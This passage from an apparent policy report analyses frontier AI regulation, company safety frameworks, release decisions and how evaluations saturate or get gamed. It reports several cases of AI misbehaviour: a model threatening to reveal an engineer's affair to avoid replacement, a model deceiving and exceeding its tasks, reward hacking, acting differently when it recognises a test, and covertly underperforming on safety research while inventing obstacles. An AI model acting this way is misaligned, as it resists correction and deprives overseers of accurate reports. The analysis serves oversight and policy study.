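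The strictest rule, the July version of FRONTIER, would have required three sets of regulations within 180 days, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and a licensing system for verification organisations (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). If Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, those regulations would have been due by the end of June. Developers could then have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A single 30-day violation could have led to a $30 million penalty, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

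Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. They give no start date for MONITOR or the revised FRONTIER Act, and Hashim gives none for Anthropic's draft. If SAFE became law on the same January date, most of its duties would start in July 2028. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, so for about a year and a half the Secretary could halt a model without the safety standards and routine tests that would normally inform the decision. The department would then be in much the same position as when, by Mills's account, it sent its first letter to Anthropic.

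## Whether results change decisions when no response is fixed in advance

When no rule requires a response to a worrying test result, officials and companies can choose whether to act. Leicht predicted in 2024 that people would learn to ignore results that had no consequences. Others expect people to act anyway if a result is striking enough. Events in 2025 and 2026 offer a small test of both predictions.

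### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), only a small group got access, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had a similar tool.

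The model's propensities looked less worrying than its capabilities. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model, notes that destructive actions in testing had fallen to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. Anthropic still thought the model posed a greater alignment risk than any earlier one, presumably because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. But the company restricted access because of the hacking.

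Anthropic's own safety framework did not require this. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the framework had listed hacking only as an ability being assessed, and that a new version dropped even that mention. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally the same day.

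The decision was therefore Anthropic's own judgement. Without that decision, the company would probably have sold the model, as it had sold Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier, and attackers would have got it on the same day as defenders. Anthropic's motives may have been mixed, since alarming results are also good publicity.

General access came nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released two related models but kept the Preview restricted, according to mythos.one, a website about the models. Fable 5 passes high-risk questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 drops some of these safeguards for trusted partners. The test results delayed public access and led to extra safeguards, but they did not keep this class of model off the market.

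### From the announcement to the June order

The announcement also affected US policy. President Trump had tried to keep AI regulation to a minimum, but eight weeks after the announcement he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal testing. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that Mythos Preview had caused alarm in Washington.

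The White House cancelled a signing planned for May because Trump feared the order would weaken the American lead over China. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, which the version he signed cut to 30.

No rule obliged the president to respond, so the response is fairly good evidence that a striking result can lead a government to act. But it covered only hacking, which was in the news, and not biological weapons, although developers had been adding safeguards against them since 2025.

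Anthropic's decision to restrict the model may have mattered as much as the test results. Officials often see alarming findings in developers' reports, but a company that gives up sales shows that it takes its warning seriously. If Anthropic had published the same results and sold the model anyway, the administration might still have acted, though probably not by June.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision concerned propensity. The company had released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the October launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also went beyond its assigned tasks without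 checking back for instructions.

Those faults were especially serious in this model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. People who leave a model to work alone are less likely to notice when it lies or exceeds its instructions.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which implies that OpenAI had a standard. It's unclear from the phrase whether that standard was a score fixed before the tests or a judgement staff made afterwards. Public pressure probably didn't cause the decision directly, because the newspaper broke the story after OpenAI had decided, though the company may have feared a later scandal.

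Without the cancellation, customers would have had the model in October. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost relatively little by waiting. The case shows that a company will give up one update because of a bad propensity result. The evidence would be stronger if the company had given up a model that most of its revenue depended on. Cancelling a launch also doesn't stop staff from using the model inside the company.

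### Releases that went ahead

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a more ambiguous case. Apollo Research tested an early version, found a high rate of scheming and deception, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally. Leicht had asked evaluators to make this kind of clear recommendation. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problems, and it released a later version.

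It is hard to tell whether the advice made a difference, because developers seldom release early versions anyway. The finished model also produced worrying results. In one artificial scenario described in Anthropic's system card, it learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In 84% of trials, it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic published this figure and released the model on the same day.

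METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and vague questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

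METR published this review in May 2026, about three months after the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so the review probably led to changes in the report but didn't affect the decision to release the model. Since METR agreed that the risk was very low, Anthropic had no reason to withdraw the model. But a weak safety argument had not delayed the release, and if the model had been dangerous, the review would have come too late to keep it from being released.

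### How company frameworks fix a response

Company safety frameworks are supposed to leave less room for judgement after a bad result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. That version set no such level for deception, the fault that later stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

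The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds below these levels to give it time to prepare. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case and have the company's own reviewers approve it before general release. For some abilities in AI research, this also applies to large-scale internal use.

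Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain its present filters, access controls and security, or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
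| A model can replace the rare specialists who could design new weapons of this kind | Apply the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, with stronger security |
| A model has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that could lead to a later catastrophe | Report publicly on its abilities, propensities and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
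| AI can replace the company's researchers, or has doubled the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, test alignment, and publish reports for outside review | A strong argument that users, employees and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The middle column does not require Anthropic to pause development or withhold a model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the right-hand column unilaterally.

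Frameworks like these led to action in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also as a precaution. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking, but not the critical level.

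All three models went on sale. The rule led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards. They might have added some of these anyway, but the rule required them to be in place by the day of release. Anthropic considers the pressure of this deadline a past success of its policy.

### Rewriting the rules

Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. Under a new version of the policy, which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the standard no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but lowering a requirement days before it applies makes it hard for outsiders to know how much they could have relied on the original promise.

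Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that this implied the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 removed that language and turned the strictest security requirement, protection against theft by a foreign state, into a recommendation for the industry.

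Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose influence over safety. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The second was that reaching a threshold could bring enormous costs, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it had reached one.

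Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an escape clause already let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also welcome a new duty to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must explain why the company went ahead with its models and must cover some models used only internally.

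One remaining worry is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Another is that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks may copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting. A third is that a critical risk report could not signal danger to the public and government as clearly as a pause would have.

The new policy took effect on the day that staff started using Mythos Preview, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the commitment because of the model, since a revision of this size takes longer than a day to prepare. Still, no framework can bind a company that is free to rewrite it, and a company is most tempted to do so when a strict rule is about to become burdensome. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, according to its list of versions.

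### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Two of the new versions changed the threshold for AI research. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds, and the lower one was met by a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model had met it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and replaced both thresholds with a single one, met by a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By the time of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had changed the threshold again.

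Under the July definition, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Alternatively, the company could "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

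In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27 times, which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

The effect on researchers has to be larger still. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. If computing power stays fixed, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the work done, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much at first, and perhaps ten times today because the easier ideas have already been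 found. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

METR staff measured the acceleration during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

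The main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

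The confidence interval includes the threshold of 2, so, as in the hospital example, a precautionary rule would count the threshold as met and a rule that requires proof would not. Anthropic's policy leaves the choice between these rules to the company, which has to "determine" that the threshold is met.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing and shows that the company's public position changed quickly.

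| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that leading indicators suggest an acceleration of less than two times |
| 26 October | The first prospectus warns that the company may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | The second version admits that this has happened before and says the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
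| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says that the model does not appear to have met the threshold |
| 10 November | The third version says that the company has met it |

Anthropic explained that it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The last two statements can both be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress.

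Counting expected progress makes sense for a warning threshold. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built its present models, so a threshold based only on those scores will be triggered late. However, outsiders find it harder to check a forecast than a score. Zinner notes that the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it.

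METR's access only partly solved this problem. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

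In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurements, so this was bound to be a matter of judgement.

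A rule, a judgement and outside pressure probably all contributed to the November statement. The policy set the threshold, and Anthropic judged that it had met it. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and Cotra, who works there but had not seen the unredacted report, had publicly concluded that Anthropic was over the threshold. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Public evidence can't show which of these mattered most. But without a published threshold, METR would have had no standard to compare its estimate with, and Anthropic could not have declared that it had met one.

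The declaration has had modest consequences so far. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its plan for this threshold consists of the measures in the last row of the earlier table, several of which it had already been working on. One is an internal team or automated system that is better at finding ways around the company's safeguards than outsiders who compete for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this measure on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic would probably be doing much the same work now without the declaration.

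Under the 2025 policy, the same declaration could have led to a pause or forced Anthropic to use its escape clause, so the company might have been much slower to make it. This fits the argument that severe consequences discourage companies from admitting that they have reached a threshold. One remedy is to have someone outside the company decide whether it has reached one. A rule could then have serious consequences without relying on the developer to report against its own interests.

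### How much the cases can show

The Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra cases disprove the strongest form of Leicht's prediction, that developers always ignore results when no published rule specifies a response. They don't show how often developers respond. The two companies held back a model half the time if they had four comparably alarming results in this period, but only 5% of the time if they had 40. Outsiders can't count these results because companies choose much of what they publish.

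The cases are also likely unusual. Both models came from rich companies with other products to sell, at a time when AI safety was getting a lot of attention. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. These decisions are evidence that two developers were willing on two occasions. A company with less money or a rival close behind might have chosen differently.

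These cases also don't show that a binding rule would have done better. The company rules of 2025 produced safeguards, but Anthropic removed the most demanding rule, its implied promise to pause, before it was ever tested. It is also impossible to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused serious harm, or whether OpenAI lost a useful product for little benefit.

Leicht's argument is mainly about habit, and two years is too short a time to test it. Later cases would provide better evidence if developers wrote down before each test which results would make them delay a release. An outside evaluator with METR's level of access could then check whether they delayed the release when those results occurred.

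## Whether a test stays valid once a rule depends on it

A developer that writes down in advance which test results would delay a release needs the test to still measure the same thing when the results arrive. By then, models may have improved so much that they all score near the top. The developer, or the model itself, may also have found a way to change the score without changing the ability or behaviour the test is meant to measure. Supporters of standing frameworks think a good procedure can keep up with these changes, while sceptics expect any test written into a rule to become useless quickly.

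### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, the attack has 32 steps and takes a security professional about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next-best model averaged 16 steps.

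OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's attack simulations (dig.watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), so the ability was not limited to one company. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

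AISI meanwhile built harder ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and, unlike earlier ranges, has no weak path planted for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether a model can discover a way in and exploit it on its own.

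| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

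AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure capability, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack. The number of runs is also small. By the Wilson formula used earlier, 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%, although the lower rate would matter little to an attacker who can try again for $168.

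Success r, on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as the other. Evaluators can therefore keep a test useful for longer by recording more than whether the model passed.

A threshold can still be right after models saturate its test. A model that can take over a well-defended network is still dangerous when every competing model can do the same. But a test that a model always passes gives no information about the next level up, so it cannot, for example, mark the boundary of the higher risk tier that the EU Code requires.

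Models had still not reached the maximum score on other hacking tests. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Irregular's Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15%, 17% and zero. Both models scored higher on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that human difficulty ratings only roughly predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

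### How long tests and laws last

The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam published in 2020. The best model at the time, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Developers then stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

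Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, have bunched together in the same way. According to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, all frontier models now score between 91% and 95%, a range of eight questions. Experts in each field score about 65%. A single run at 93% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the ranking.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects, stayed useful for less time. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These faults make each other worse, because when a check rejects correct solutions, a model that remembers the expected answer has an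 advantage over one that solves the problem in its own way.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks that major developers had used. Nearly half were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones. Keeping the questions private made no difference, probably because most saturation comes from real improvement, which secrecy doesn't prevent.

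Laws often take as long to come into force as a benchmark takes to wear out.

| Test or law | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Published in 2020 | Developers stop reporting scores, about 2025 | About 5 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Released in August 2024 | OpenAI gives it up in February 2026 | 18 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposed in April 2021 | First duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 | 4 years and 3 months |
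| New York's RAISE Act | Passed in June 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 | 18 months |

If the European Commission had written MMLU into its 2021 proposal, models would have scored above 90% before any developer was required to run the test. Zero Energy did not last through one round of testing.

Even a much harder test can become too easy within a year or two. According to gentic.news, a small news site, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking ability from 8 months to 4.7. Suppose a new test requires eight times the ability of today's best model, or three doublings. It would last 24 months at the old rate but only about 14 at the new one. Officials have a much better chance of keeping up with the models if they can replace a test without new legislation, as the NSA's director can with the classified US benchmark.

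Compute thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to build capable models with less compute. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. If that figure includes all the training that state laws count, these models are not "frontier models" under California's law or under the New York and Illinois laws, which have not yet taken effect.

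### Measures built to outlast a single test

METR turns the measure of task length introduced earlier into a single number, the time horizon. It fits a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a person needs, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, because four is as many times greater than one as 16 is greater than four. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

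A time horizon measured in hours has no upper limit, and people can understand it without knowing the test questions. But the test has a limited number of tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon is longer than the longest task, and any exact figure is largely guesswork. The news site tokenfeed reports that METR could not reliably measure Mythos Preview for this reason. Adding longer tasks is expensive. At $100 an hour, timing one person on a month-long task of 160 hours would cost $16,000, and one person's time is a poor baseline.

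Most of the tasks involve programming, and the longer ones tend to require more specialised knowledge, so a rising horizon may partly reflect greater knowledge rather than a greater ability to keep going. A 50% success rate is too low for an employer who needs reliable work, but a criminal who can try repeatedly may need only a much lower one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, using the standard test theory described at the start. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, notes that the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale and does not require every model to take every test. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Evaluators can then retire the old benchmark and continue the series of scores.

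Both measures show that progress has sped up, but they differ on when and by how much. Epoch AI found that the best index score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, while the time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. The index is also imprecise for a legal threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A threshold of 155 would fall within that interval, raising the same problem as the 17 hospital tasks out of 40.

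Putting the index straight into a rule could cause other problems. A single average can hide a dangerous strength in biology if results elsewhere are mediocre. Each new benchmark or model changes the calculation slightly, so an unchanged model could cross a legal threshold months after its release. A ten-point gain may also mean more in one part of the scale than in another.

Companies can also build private versions. According to the same site's page on *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores can't be directly compared with the public ones.

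### Scores that people have a reason to change

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when authorities use them for control, a pattern now called Goodhart's law. An AI model's test score can be written as S = A + G, where A is the model's real ability and G is everything else that affects the score, such as familiarity with the questions. S may be a good guide to A while little depends on it. Once a release depends on S, the developer has a reason to raise G, which is often easier than raising A.

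A developer benefits from a higher score when it wants to advertise its model or pass a safety test, but from a lower score on a test of dangerous ability. It may get the lower score simply by putting little effort into eliciting that ability.

Developers can raise a score without training on any test questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that the site's policy let companies publish their best result and withhold the rest. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above the versions' true level.

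Familiarity with the questions is harder to separate from ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the 61-point gap may come from the model having seen the older vulnerabilities in training, and some may come from the newer ones being harder. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

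Models also exploit a test's scoring without being told to. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of AI research tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would have counted some of those runs as good research. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%.

### Models that recognise a test

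For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be from a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

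Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used training to reduce the rate at which o3 took covert actions, such as hiding that it had broken a rule, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

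Volkswagen did something similar on purpose, in an industry with decades of official testing. It put software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The official procedure was public and hardly varied, so engineers knew what the software should look for. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and the EU later added road tests to its procedure.

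A model can also do worse when someone describes the same kind of work differently. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

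The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The experiment shows that a description can change a score by more than a third without an obvious sign, though it used research tasks rather than tests of dangerous ability, so it doesn't show that the model hides its hacking skills from evaluators. If a model that could solve 27 of the 40 practice break-ins lost the same proportion, it would solve only 17. Under the proof-first rule described earlier, the regulator would restrict the model if it solved 27 but not if it solved 17.

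### Limiting progress by perplexity

Goodhart's law is now central to a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep humans in charge. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety methods and as human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

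Such a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI had published the loss-based proposal described earlier only eight days before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses perplexity, which is calculated from a model's predictions of text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

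*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The newest models have losses below 0.8, where Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

Loss avoids some of the problems of ordinary benchmarks. Models have no answer key to memorise if the text is private, and they can keep improving their predictions long after they have saturated an exam. Developers can measure loss before the later stages of training, and Kaplan agrees that it helps them forecast how strong a model will be.

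It can also reveal changes that other measures might miss. METR staff examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025, at 0.156 a year compared with 0.022. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

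OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. Competitors would find it hard to train on that code, but they also can't use it to test their own models. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

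Kaplan's reply of 4 December makes three objections, starting with the omission of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's private version of the Epoch index. The last two columns apply limits chosen here only for illustration.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Below a loss limit of 0.90? | Above a score limit of 145? |
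|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | No | No |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's scores, but Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph also suggests that models with similar losses can differ in capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had similar losses, so a loss limit would have missed most of the progress between them.

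Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse by changing how it trains a model, without making the model weaker. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Nobody had a reason to inflate the losses that OpenAI has published, so their close relationship with ability is weak evidence that it would hold under a limit.

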